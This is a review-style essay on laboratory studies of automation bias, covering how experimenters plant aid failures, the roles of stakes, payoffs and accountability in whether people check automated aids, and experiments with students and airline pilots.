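# Stakes, incentives and accountability in laboratory studies of automation

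## Why a missed automation failure costs a laboratory participant nothing

In a laboratory automation experiment, a participant shares a task with an automated aid, which is a system, such as an AI model, that monitors, alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the final decision. The aid fails at moments the experimenter has chosen, and the experimenter records whether the participant notices. Psychologists and engineers have run these experiments since the 1990s, first with simulated flight tasks and lately with AI advice, to learn how reliably people in cockpits and clinics will catch a machine's mistakes.

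Most participants are students or other volunteers, who lose nothing if they miss an automation failure. For the operators they stand in for, a miss may mean the loss of lives, money or a career. If stakes (what a person gains or loses by being right or wrong) change how carefully people check a machine, then findings from these participants may mislead about operators, and it is not obvious in which direction.

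### How experimenters plant a failure

A typical experiment gives the participant several tasks at once. One task keeps the hands and eyes busy while an automated aid monitors another, so the participant is tempted to leave the second task to the aid. An automation failure is an event that the aid misses or gets wrong. A good aid rarely fails in real work, and often nobody knows about a failure until afterwards, so the experimenter plants a few. Every participant then meets the same failures, the experimenter knows the right response to each, and a second group can face the same events without the aid.

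Planted failures lead participants to make two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a gauge moves into its danger zone, the aid gives no alert, and the participant therefore does nothing. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid although better information was available, as when the aid reports a danger that the gauge plainly does not show and the participant presses the button anyway. Researchers attribute both errors to automation bias, the tendency to let an aid replace one's own search for information. These terms come from aviation research, but Romeo and Conti (2025) apply nearly the same definitions to AI advice in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies.

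Reliance is acting on an aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking it independently. Verification is comparing the output with other information before acting. Reliance is often sensible, since a good aid is right most of the time. It becomes overreliance when the person follows the aid and the aid is wrong. These experiments can detect overreliance only through the handful of failures the researchers plant, so their results depend mostly on those events.

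### The flight-task experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an aid. Skitka describes the procedure most fully in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center.

Eighty undergraduates, each alone in a cubicle, flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each. In one quarter of the screen, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle. This task was continuous and demanded the most attention. A second quarter showed a map, and each time the aircraft passed a waypoint, the student pressed one of two buttons, depending on the waypoint's colour. A third showed gauges. When a gauge went into the red, the student pressed its button, or a reset button if three went red together. For half of the students, the fourth quarter showed messages from an automated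 monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The other half had to watch the map and gauges themselves.

The experimenter told the aided students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always accurate. The eight flights included 100 events. The aid gave no prompt on six of them, and on six others it gave an instruction that the map or the gauges contradicted.

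Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average. Students without it, facing the same six events, missed 0.18. The scoring was lenient, too: pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as having noticed. Of the six wrong instructions, the aided students followed 3.92 on average, and 23.1 percent of them followed all six. (The unaided students received no instructions, so commission errors have no comparison group.)

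In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without automation outperformed people with it. That is true of the planted failures, but over all 100 events the aided students did somewhat better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because correct prompts helped them on the ordinary events. The alarming part of the result got more attention. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a reason for concern about modern cockpit design, which is a large extrapolation from eighty students using joysticks.

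In a questionnaire after the last flight, the aided students estimated that the aid had alerted them to about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent, and they underrated the accuracy of its instructions by nearly as much. Yet they had followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints also made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). With 39 people in the analysis, these figures are rough, and students who had relied on the aid all session might simply have reported that afterwards.

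### What a miss costs a student, a pilot and a radiologist

If a student in this experiment missed a gauge, the gauge returned to a safe reading after ten seconds and the aircraft did not crash. The students took part to fulfil part of a course requirement, and Skitka describes no bonus for a good score, no penalty for a bad one and no requirement to explain a miss to anyone. Some of the students surely wanted to do well, but it is hard to find any stake other than pride.

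A follow-up experiment in the same report had similar terms. Its 144 participants were students, who flew the simulation alone or in pairs for partial course credit. The experimenter told some of them that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. Requiring checks did not reliably reduce commission errors, and neither did adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Nobody faced a penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the order failed because students could ignore it without one. Training did reduce commission errors without a penalty. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand made 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. Their omission errors did not fall.

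An airline pilot, unlike a laboratory participant, can lose a licence for a lapse in monitoring. In October 2009 two Northwest Airlines pilots flew 150 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. They told investigators that they had been working on their laptops and had lost track of time and place, according to Associated Press' *FAA revokes licenses of wayward Northwest pilots*. The US Federal Aviation Administration revoked both licences within a week. A later settlement let the pilots apply for new ones, but not until more than ten months after the flight, according to MPR News' *Pilots who overshot airport reach deal with FAA* (2010). No automation had failed, but an omission error consists of the same lapse in monitoring.

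The consequences can be much worse outside the laboratory. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. In its other example, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

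If software marks nothing on a scan and the radiologist misses a tumour, the patient suffers the bodily harm, but the radiologist may also face a complaint, a lawsuit or the knowledge of having missed it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), a philosophical article, argues that operators are plausibly negligent if they rely on an aid's cue, or on the absence of one, without checking contrary evidence that is easy to reach. Nobody would call the student with the gauges negligent for doing the same.

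### Vulnerability in the definition of trust

The missing stakes are a problem for theory as well as for realism. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Students in the flight task faced a lot of uncertainty, since they could not tell when the aid would fail next, but almost no vulnerability, because a failure could not hurt them.

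Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about the aid shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if time, workload and effort allow. An operator may trust an aid but be too busy to switch it on. Someone may doubt an aid but follow it anyway because checking is a nuisance and a mistake has no consequences, which would explain why students who thought poorly of the aid still obeyed it.

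Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, argue that without vulnerability, researchers are measuring confidence and should not call it trust. In their example, a patient who accepts a doctor's proposed treatment shows confidence if the illness is mild and side effects are unlikely, but trust if the side effects could be serious and the patient has weighed the alternatives. They reviewed 83 papers and found 12 studies with no element of vulnerability. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 attached real outcomes to participants' decisions, such as money or lost time, and 48 used virtual ones, such as game points or a simulated car accident (some used both).

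*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) also holds that misplaced trust must have some downside for participants and that they must be aware of the risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further, arguing that asking users whether they trust a model on a trivial task evaluates neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

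This weakens the flight-task result less than it may at first seem. Skitka and colleagues counted the events participants missed and the instructions they obeyed. These are behaviour, whatever the attitude behind them, so the counts remain valid however trust is defined. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise treat reliance as separate from trust and measurable by whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Their review also shows that recent AI experiments remain far from professional work, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices and 7 used a simulated AI.

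The definition does, however, raise an empirical question that the count doesn't answer. The students may have followed the aid because checking took effort and errors had no consequences for them, in which case real stakes should make people check more. Or the joystick task may have taken up their attention so that they didn't see the gauge that contradicted the aid, in which case a person facing serious consequences might miss it too. The results fit both explanations, and distinguishing between them requires changing the stakes while keeping the rest of the task the same.

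### Ways of adding consequences

Researchers cannot put participants in real danger, so they look for substitutes. One is accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions or performance to someone else. An experimenter might tell participants before they start that they will have to explain their results in an interview. According to Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) in *An accountability account*, the person must expect a possible evaluation by an audience that matters to them, with rewards or sanctions that depend on the verdict. The evaluation need not actually take place.

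These experiments require a distinction between responsibility and accountability, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A person can be responsible for a task or a mistake with nobody watching. Accountability, in the usage that Hall and colleagues describe, adds an external audience. Ordinary employees also seem to distinguish the two. In *Judgments of Responsibility Versus Accountability*, 286 working adults judged workplace mistakes, and their views of who had caused a mistake (responsibility) were related to, but distinct from, their views of who deserved punishment for it (accountability). The students in the flight task were responsible for the gauges, but the procedure did not explicitly make them accountable to anyone for them.

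Performance pay is a more direct substitute because it ties participants' earnings to their results, whereas a flat fee or course credit is the same for everyone who turns up. The scheme may only add a bonus for correct decisions, or it may also deduct money for wrong ones. It doesn't require an audience or an explanation of the participant's decisions.

The remaining approach changes situational risk, the probability of a bad event in the task multiplied by its severity for the person. A one-in-fifty chance of losing ten minutes and a one-in-five chance of losing one minute carry the same risk, 0.2 minutes. The bad event may be fictional, such as danger to an imaginary convoy in a cover story, or it may affect the participants themselves, who might have to stay longer after performing poorly or see themselves fall from a height in virtual reality. A pilot faces an inquiry, the loss of an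 income and a possible crash all at once. Experimenters usually add one consequence at a time, which makes its effect easier to identify but the situation less like a pilot's.

Whichever they choose, experimenters need a manipulation check, a measurement of whether participants noticed and felt what the experimenter tried to change. It is often a question at the end of the session. The check matters especially for accountability, which Hall and colleagues describe as a state of mind, so a threatened interview adds no stakes if the participant forgets it or does not believe it. Participants can miss even plain facts. In the flight-task experiment, 3 of the 40 aided students reported afterwards that the aid was completely reliable, although the experimenter had told them it was not.

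## When checking an automated aid is worth the effort

Checking an automated aid takes time or attention and helps only if the aid was wrong. Whether a person with nothing at stake should check therefore depends partly on whether the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Researchers can use the same comparison to judge what people in experiments do.

### The checking rule

Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong on a given event, q the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss if the error gets through and c the cost of checking. Someone who never checks loses L whenever the aid is wrong, an average of p × L per event. Someone who always checks pays c every time and still loses L when a check fails to reveal an error, an average of c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is the cheaper policy when

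p × q × L > c

that is, when the average loss that a check prevents is larger than the cost of making it.

The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. A radiologist who rechecks a scan the software read correctly may abandon the right answer. The average harm from such mistakes should be added to c on the right-hand side. With a very accurate aid, it may even exceed c, because nearly every check is then of correct output.

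Suppose a check takes five seconds and always reveals an error (q = 1), and the person's time is worth £9 an hour, or a quarter of a penny per second. The check then costs 1.25 pence. If the aid errs on 6 percent of events, about as often as the aid in Skitka's flight task, checking is worthwhile only when a miss costs more than 1.25 ÷ 0.06, or about 21 pence. If a check revealed only half of the errors, that figure would double to about 42 pence. A participant who gets the same course credit whatever happens loses nothing from a miss (L = 0), so checking is never worthwhile for that participant, however often the aid fails.

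If the aid errs once in 100,000 events, as a good aid in real work might, the same five-second check pays only when a miss costs more than £1,250, because the worker spends about 139 hours on checks for each error found. A missed tumour or a crash costs far more than that, so checking may still be worthwhile. Compared with real work, laboratory studies have a higher error rate (p), which makes checking more worthwhile, but a smaller loss from each miss (L), which has the opposite effect.

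These figures suit an aid that has just given an instruction, because the person knows that there is something to check. Checking takes more effort when the aid is silent. The eight simulated flights lasted 4,000 seconds in all, and a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, so a student who wanted to catch every unannounced event would have had to look about 400 times to find six. p is therefore 1.5 percent per look, and the break-even loss is about 83 pence. A student who weighed effort against possible loss would check an instruction more readily than look for an unannounced event. Skitka's students seem to have done the reverse, since they followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions but missed only 41 percent of the unannounced events. The comparison is rough, because a gauge that turns red may catch the eye without any deliberate check, but the students don't appear to have weighed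 effort against loss carefully.

Whether a check is worth the effort also depends on whose losses are counted. A radiologist who weighed only personal consequences would check less than the patient would want. Accountability and performance pay are attempts to shift more of the loss to the person who decides whether to check. That person also bears the effort of checking. The students in the flight task saved no time by skipping a check, since the flights lasted equally long either way, but they saved attention for the joystick task, and it is hard to put a monetary value on that attention.

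### Payoffs for answering an alarm

Some alarms leave no time or means for a check, and the operator can only respond or ignore them. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions on uncertain evidence, distinguishes four outcomes. Responding to a real danger is a hit and ignoring one is a miss. Responding when there is no danger is a false alarm, and doing nothing when there is no danger is a correct rejection. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, gave participants these payoffs, in points:

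| | Danger is present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Hit: +2 | False alarm: −2 |
| Ignore | Miss: −2 | Correct rejection: +2 |

The best threshold for responding depends on these four numbers and on r, the event rate, which is the share of all occasions on which danger is present:

threshold = [(1 − r) ÷ r] × [(correct rejection − false alarm) ÷ (hit − miss)]

The operator compares this threshold with the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely the alarm is to sound when there is danger than when there is none. Responding is worthwhile if the evidence is stronger than the threshold. The threshold is higher when danger is rarer, and lower when the consequences of missing it are worse.

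In Wiczorek and Manzey's task, the alarm sounded for 80 percent of the bad items and 40 percent of the good ones, so the strength of the evidence was 2. Both payoff differences in the table are 4, so they cancel out and the threshold is (1 − r) ÷ r. This drops below 2 when danger is present on more than a third of occasions. At an event rate of one third, half of all alarms are genuine, so the rule is to respond when an alarm is more likely true than false. If a miss lost 14 points instead of 2, the threshold would fall to a quarter of that value, and responding would be worthwhile once one alarm in five was genuine.

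An operator who can check an alarm before acting has three options: ignore it, respond at once, or check it first. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones and a perfect check deducts 1 point. Before that deduction, checking gains 4 points over ignoring the alarm whenever the alarm is genuine, so it is better than ignoring if more than 25 percent of alarms are genuine. It also saves 4 points over responding at once whenever the alarm is false, so it is better than responding if more than 25 percent are false. Checking is therefore the best policy when between 25 and 75 percent of alarms are genuine. Above that range the operator should respond without checking, and below it the operator should ignore the alarm and keep working. This follows the same checking rule as before, with p as the chance that what the operator would do without checking is wrong.

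### Whether people follow the payoffs

Wiczorek and Manzey's 56 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant. They earned 1.5 points for each correct chemical order they placed, while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a red light if the contents seemed faulty. Participants decided whether to click a repair button, but could not check the alarm. In five groups, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of alarms were genuine. Everyone first practised on 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong response, so they could learn how reliable the alarms were. They received €7 plus a performance bonus of up to €8, averaging €13.10 in total.

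The groups with alarms that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time responded to more than 90 percent of them, which was the better strategy under the payoffs. In the other groups, participants responded to about the same share of alarms as they believed to be genuine, a habit that psychologists call probability matching. When 30 percent of alarms are genuine, responding to a random 30 percent earns an average of 0.32 points per alarm, while ignoring all of them earns 0.8. Needless responses also take time away from ordering, which lowers the score further.

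Wiczorek and Manzey interpret the results as the product of rational consideration, in line with a 2004 proposal by the warnings researcher Joachim Meyer that operators maximise expected value. That fits the groups with good alarms better than the groups with poor ones. All five groups had the same payoffs, so the experiment shows that people respond to differences in p but not what they would do if L changed. Participants trusted the alarms least when half were genuine, presumably because those were the hardest to predict, and trust did not explain the link between perceived reliability and responding. These participants could apparently act on an estimate of the odds without much help from trust, which Lee and See place at the start of the process.

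Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008), in *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs Within a Human-Decision Aid*, did vary L, the cost of an error, along with c, the cost of verification. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. The researchers measured reliance as the percentage of trials on which a participant agreed with the aid without doing the task manually. When errors cost more, participants relied on the aid less, as the rule predicts. This is the most direct evidence in this group of experiments that stakes affect how much people check, though it comes from only 32 people.

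According to the abstract, participants relied on the aid more when verification cost less. This is puzzling, because the rule predicts that people will check more, and so rely less, when a check costs less. Either participants did not treat this cost as the rule assumes, or the abstract has the direction reversed. Younger participants adjusted more than older ones as the costs changed. Rogers's *Progress Report Summary*, an account of the research programme behind the experiment, reports no significant difference between the two age groups in overall reliance.

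Ezer and colleagues also found that participants tended to rely on the aid too little, whereas the usual worry is that people rely on aids too much. Whether reliance is too low depends on the standard used. Schuler's 2024 dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes one that Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2003, under which it is a mistake to distrust an aid that is more accurate than its user or to trust one that is less accurate. That standard leaves out the time and effort of checking. An aid slightly less accurate than its user may still be worth following if the task takes a minute by hand and errors do little harm.

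Where people can check, they generally check less as the aid gets better. Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people more often obeyed alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms was genuine, and more often did nothing without checking when silence was a better sign of safety. Checking appeared to decline more steeply for silences than for alarms (regression coefficients of −0.90 and −0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.08).

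When an alarm system is unreliable, people may check its alarms more than the payoffs justify. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments on alarm reliability, workload and the ability to check whether an alarm was valid. Participants who could check did so for most of the alarms from a poor system instead of ignoring them. Whether this was wasteful depends on c. If c is 1 point for a perfect check, then under the payoffs in the table, checking would be wasteful only if fewer than a quarter of the alarms were genuine.

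People seem to learn from payoffs when they see the results. In Schuler's experiment, 125 participants did a tracking task while searching images for threats with the help of an imperfect aid. With feedback after each trial, their behaviour moved towards an optimum that Schuler had calculated for people who can check the aid, though Schuler adds that this optimum needs further testing. Participants also gave up some accuracy at finding threats to attend to the tracking. Judged only by the threats they missed, they would have seemed to be monitoring worse, although they were trying to raise their total score.

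An aid can help operators decide when to check it by signalling how likely each alert is to be correct. Likelihood alarm systems use different alerts for different degrees of certainty, so an operator can reserve checks for the doubtful ones. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey combined these systems with access to validity information in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. The gain may be modest, since participants whom Schuler gave information about likelihoods adjusted only slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience.

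Experience outside the laboratory can also matter. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, used a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system and a manual tracking task. People who had operated agricultural vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarms than people who had not. They may have considered a collision more serious, which would mean a larger L than the experimenter had set, or they may have encountered many unreliable alarms. The comparison can't separate these explanations because experience with agricultural vehicles wasn't randomly assigned.

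### Complacency or a sensible use of attention

Human factors researchers often describe insufficient monitoring of an aid as complacency. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected to the term. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They added that the fault may lie in poor system design. The checking rule gives the objection some support, because a person who skips a check that takes more effort than it is worth has made no mistake.

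On this argument, observers are complacent only if they look at something less often than is optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site. Missing a failure does not prove complacency, because even an observer who checks at the optimal rate will miss some. If the best use of a student's attention in the flight task were one glance at the gauges every 20 seconds, the student would still have a 50% chance of missing a gauge that turned red for ten seconds, without any error of judgement. To show complacency, an experimenter would need to record where participants looked and compare that with a calculated optimum.

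In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to calculate how people should divide their attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and they applied it to data that other researchers had already reported. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than the recommended strategy. But their monitoring became more efficient as the session went on, and Bagheri and Jamieson argue that complacency should not produce that pattern.

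Their model also implies, surprisingly, that the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the checking rule p matters. The two are compatible if a miss is so much worse than a glance that glancing is worthwhile even with the most reliable automation in the experiment. If the experiment assigned different values to misses and glances, the answer would differ. Whether someone is judged complacent can therefore depend on values that the researcher chose.

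The weak point in Moray's defence is that skipping a check is sensible only if people have a fair idea of p, and in real work they may have no way of getting one. An aid that errs once in 100,000 events would usually produce 10,000 correct outputs in a row, but an aid that errs once in 10,000 would also do so more than a third of the time. An operator who has seen such a run therefore can't easily tell which aid they have. In the earlier example, the loss that justifies a check is £1,250 for the first aid and £125 for the second.

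Aerossurance describes a railway case, with no automated aid involved, in which people judged a risk from far less experience. In May 2015, near Doncaster in England, a track team walked back from a work site without incident while trains were still running. They assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. The whole team later agreed that complacency had been a factor. The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, would drop that word and ask whether people misjudged a risk or judged it correctly and accepted it. The track team probably misjudged p in the checking rule, while the student with no stake in the gauges may have judged every part of it correctly.

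The reply to Moray rests on the instructions. An experimenter who asks participants to watch the gauges has already decided that watching is worth the effort, and people who agree to take part aren't free to stop watching because they gain nothing from it. On this view, a skipped check is a lapse even when the student loses nothing by skipping it. The reply has some force for the follow-up flight experiment, in which the experimenter told some students that they must check the aid's instructions. It has less force where the experimenter also asks for good tracking and never says how much tracking a missed gauge is worth, because participants then have to decide that themselves. Wiczorek and Manzey did state the values in their task, 2 points for a container and 1.5 for an order, so one can call it a mistake rather than a preference when their participants answered alarms that were usually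 false.

People may sometimes skip a check without deciding to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, argues that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. It reports that both occur in experts and novices, and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training can still reduce some errors, as Skitka's did with commission errors. But an expert in a simulator may have no more to lose than a student, so these results don't show what effect a larger potential loss (L) would have.

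## Accountability experiments with students and airline pilots

A student who expects to explain a missed gauge to a researcher stands to lose at least some dignity. In the checking rule, this expectation raises L above zero without changing the aid, the gauges or the effort of a check. The idea came from social psychology, where Philip Tetlock and others found in the 1980s that people often weigh evidence more carefully when they expect to have to justify their conclusions.

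### What people do when they expect to justify a judgment

Tetlock's early experiments tested whether accountability reduced familiar errors of judgment. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) summarises three of these experiments. People forming an impression of someone usually give too much weight to what they learn first, but participants who expected to justify their views paid attention to all the evidence and revised their impression when later facts contradicted it. People reading an essay tend to assume that the writer believes it, even if the writer was under pressure to take that side. Accountable participants made more allowance for the pressure. They were also less overconfident in their predictions about other people's personalities.

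Other experiments were less encouraging. In 1979, Fox and Staw found that decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Expecting to justify themselves seems to have made them defend the policy when they should have reconsidered it.

Tetlock and colleagues suspected that the result depends on what people know about their audience and on whether they have already taken a position. They asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The experimenter promised one group that their answers were confidential and untraceable, and would go to researchers at another institution. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant, on tape. Some knew nothing about this person's politics, some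 expected a liberal, and some expected a conservative. Participants wrote their thoughts on each issue either before or after they committed to a position, and the researchers scored the thoughts for complexity. A flat statement that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. An answer that compared victims' and criminals' points of view, and then supported the death penalty under certain conditions, scored 5.

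The results supported all three predictions. Participants who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated opinions towards the listener's views, which takes little thought. Those who did not know the listener's politics had to anticipate objections from any direction, and they thought in more complex ways. Participants who had already committed to a position put most of their effort into defending it.

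Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review with 190 references, set out when accountability is most likely to improve thinking. Before deciding, people should know that they will have to justify themselves, but they should not know the audience's views. The audience should judge how they reached the decision (process accountability) rather than how it turned out (outcome accountability), since a careful decision can turn out badly by chance.

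The advice about process looks less well supported than the rest. In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), people held accountable for both process and outcome were more accurate than people held accountable for process alone. The importance of the distinction probably depends on the task. Forecasts can fail through bad luck, but in the flight task the gauges were always right, so a student who checked them and responded accordingly was unlikely to get a bad result.

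Accountability also varies in many other ways. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that the audience may be a superior or an equal, collaborative or adversarial, tolerant of dissent or not. Some versions do harm. Hall and colleagues cite research linking accountability to squandered resources and more age stereotyping. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always influences how people decide, but not always for the better. An experiment therefore tests one particular arrangement of who answers to whom for what, whether or not it finds an effect.

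### Students who answered for accuracy, speed or tracking

Linda Skitka, one of Tetlock's co-authors in 1989, later applied the idea to simulated flight with Kathleen Mosier and others. Their first publication on it was a one-page conference paper from 1994, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, by Heers, Marchioro, Mosier and Skitka. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the main student experiment in 2000.

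It was not obvious that accountability would help people using an automated aid. Tetlock's participants had the evidence in front of them and could think about it more or less carefully, but a student in the flight task first has to look at the evidence, and errors probably arise at that step. Skitka gave students several written scenarios that presented conflicting recommendations from a computer and a set of gauges on equal terms. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average in a scenario about a nuclear power plant was 0.04. Individuals differed widely, but as a group the students showed no preference for the computer, and they were more likely to follow either source when it was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they never look at the contrary evidence, and seldom because they see it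 and discount it. If so, accountability can prevent most of these errors only by making people look at that evidence.

In the 2000 experiment, students without flying experience did monitoring and tracking tasks with an automated aid. The setup was similar to Skitka's 1999 comparison of people with and without an aid, but this time every group had one. The groups differed in what the researchers told them they would be accountable for. One group was accountable for its overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their tracking or the speed of their responses. The last group was not accountable for any aspect of its performance.

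In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) write that accountability for overall performance or for accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors. Students who made fewer errors also verified more, and response times did not differ between the groups. They take this as evidence that accountability made students more vigilant when making decisions and that checking took no significant time.

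Their account gives the direction of these differences but no error counts, so it's hard to say how much accountability helped. There was probably a lot of room for improvement. In Skitka's follow-up experiment with one- and two-person crews, which involved no accountability, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six, and 3.25 commission errors. Almost 80 percent made at least two commission errors.

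In that follow-up, ordering participants to verify every instruction did not reliably reduce commission errors (3.31 with the order, 3.84 without). Accountability for accuracy, which had succeeded, left the method to the students but meant they would have to explain the result. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments had different participants. But it fits the checking rule, under which an order to check does not affect whether checking is worthwhile unless ignoring the order has consequences.

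Accountability for speed or tracking brought no such benefit, which narrows down why the other groups improved. If the prospect of judgment made students more alert or more eager to please, it should have reduced errors whatever they expected the researcher to judge. Instead, students seem to have focused on what they expected to be judged on. Students accountable for speed had good reason to press the button as soon as the aid recommended it, since checking the gauge could only delay them, and students accountable for tracking had reason to keep watching the moving circle. Both groups had something to lose, but it didn't depend on catching the aid's mistakes.

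"High stakes" is therefore too vague a description of a situation in which someone uses an aid. An employer who reviews staff on how many cases they finish in an hour has made them accountable, but may have given them little reason to check the aid and some reason not to. Accountability for overall performance did reduce errors, but the effect presumably depends on people believing that the reviewer will count missed failures as part of performance.

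Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that the researcher in the earlier experiments was present and posed as an authority. People comply more readily with authority figures, as Milgram's obedience experiments showed, so the effect might come from the researcher's presence and not from the prospect of having to justify anything. But if the researcher was equally present for both groups, presence alone can't explain why students accountable for accuracy did better than students accountable for speed. The effect may still require an authority, since a student might not care about explaining a miss to someone unimportant.

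In the follow-up experiment, adding a second student to the crew made no difference to either type of error. As a possible reason, Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A partner can share the blame as well as the work, whereas someone who expects to justify a result personally cannot shift the blame so easily.

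The finding that extra checking barely slowed students' responses has two limits. Response times measure how quickly students reacted to events, but not how much attention the extra checks took from other tasks. Checking may also become harder to keep up over time, because people get worse at noticing rare events. Skitka's sessions in the flight task included a little over an hour of flying, while airline pilots may monitor for many hours. Wilkins notes that it is unknown how long the effect of accountability lasts, because most of the experiments are short.

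### Pilots and the computer that had supposedly broken down

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tried the same remedy on experienced airline pilots in an experiment published in 1998. The pilots flew in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some cockpit tasks, and the flights gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors.

The researchers told one group of pilots that the study was about how pilots perform in heavily automated cockpits. They said they would monitor and evaluate each pilot's use of the automated flight systems and collect performance data. After the flight, each pilot would have to justify their performance and the strategies behind it in an interview.

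The researchers tried to keep the other group from feeling judged. They told these pilots only that the study concerned the pilot's role in automated cockpits. They also said that the data-collection computer had broken down, so performance would not be recorded, and they did not mention an interview. The monitors at the observation station were off while the pilot was in the room, and the video camera was off and pointed away from the pilot.

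The difference in instructions had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who reported a stronger sense of accountability in a questionnaire after the flight, both for their performance and for how they had worked with the automation, were significantly more likely to check the automation against other cues. They also made fewer omission errors. In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues therefore distinguish imposed accountability, which someone else demands, from internalised accountability, which the person has accepted. They suggest that accountability works on professional pilots only if they internalise it.

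An earlier conference abstract, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), blurs this distinction. It describes accountability as an intervention tried on two populations, presumably the students and the pilots, and reports that people who "perceived themselves as accountable" were less prone to automation bias. In the 1998 results, the intervention had no detectable effect on the pilots, but those who perceived themselves as accountable tended to make fewer errors. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that the intervention worked in both populations.

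### Why the expected interview made no detectable difference

As written, the pilots' instructions met the Lerner and Tetlock conditions at least as well as the students' did. The researchers announced the interview before the flight, and the pilots would have to defend their strategies as well as their results. It is less clear what the pilots thought the researchers wanted. A pilot who heard that researchers would evaluate the use of automated systems might have guessed that they wanted to see more checking, or equally that they wanted to see someone at ease with the automation who used it fully. If pilots guessed differently, the two reactions could have cancelled out. This is speculation, but a single phrase in the instructions could have affected the results in this way.

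A simpler explanation is that airline pilots already feel accountable. At work they can face an inquiry or lose their licence, and they may bring the resulting habits into a simulator, even when a researcher tells them a computer is broken, so an interview with a psychologist would add very little. The students had no such habits and nothing else at stake, so they had much more to gain from being made accountable.

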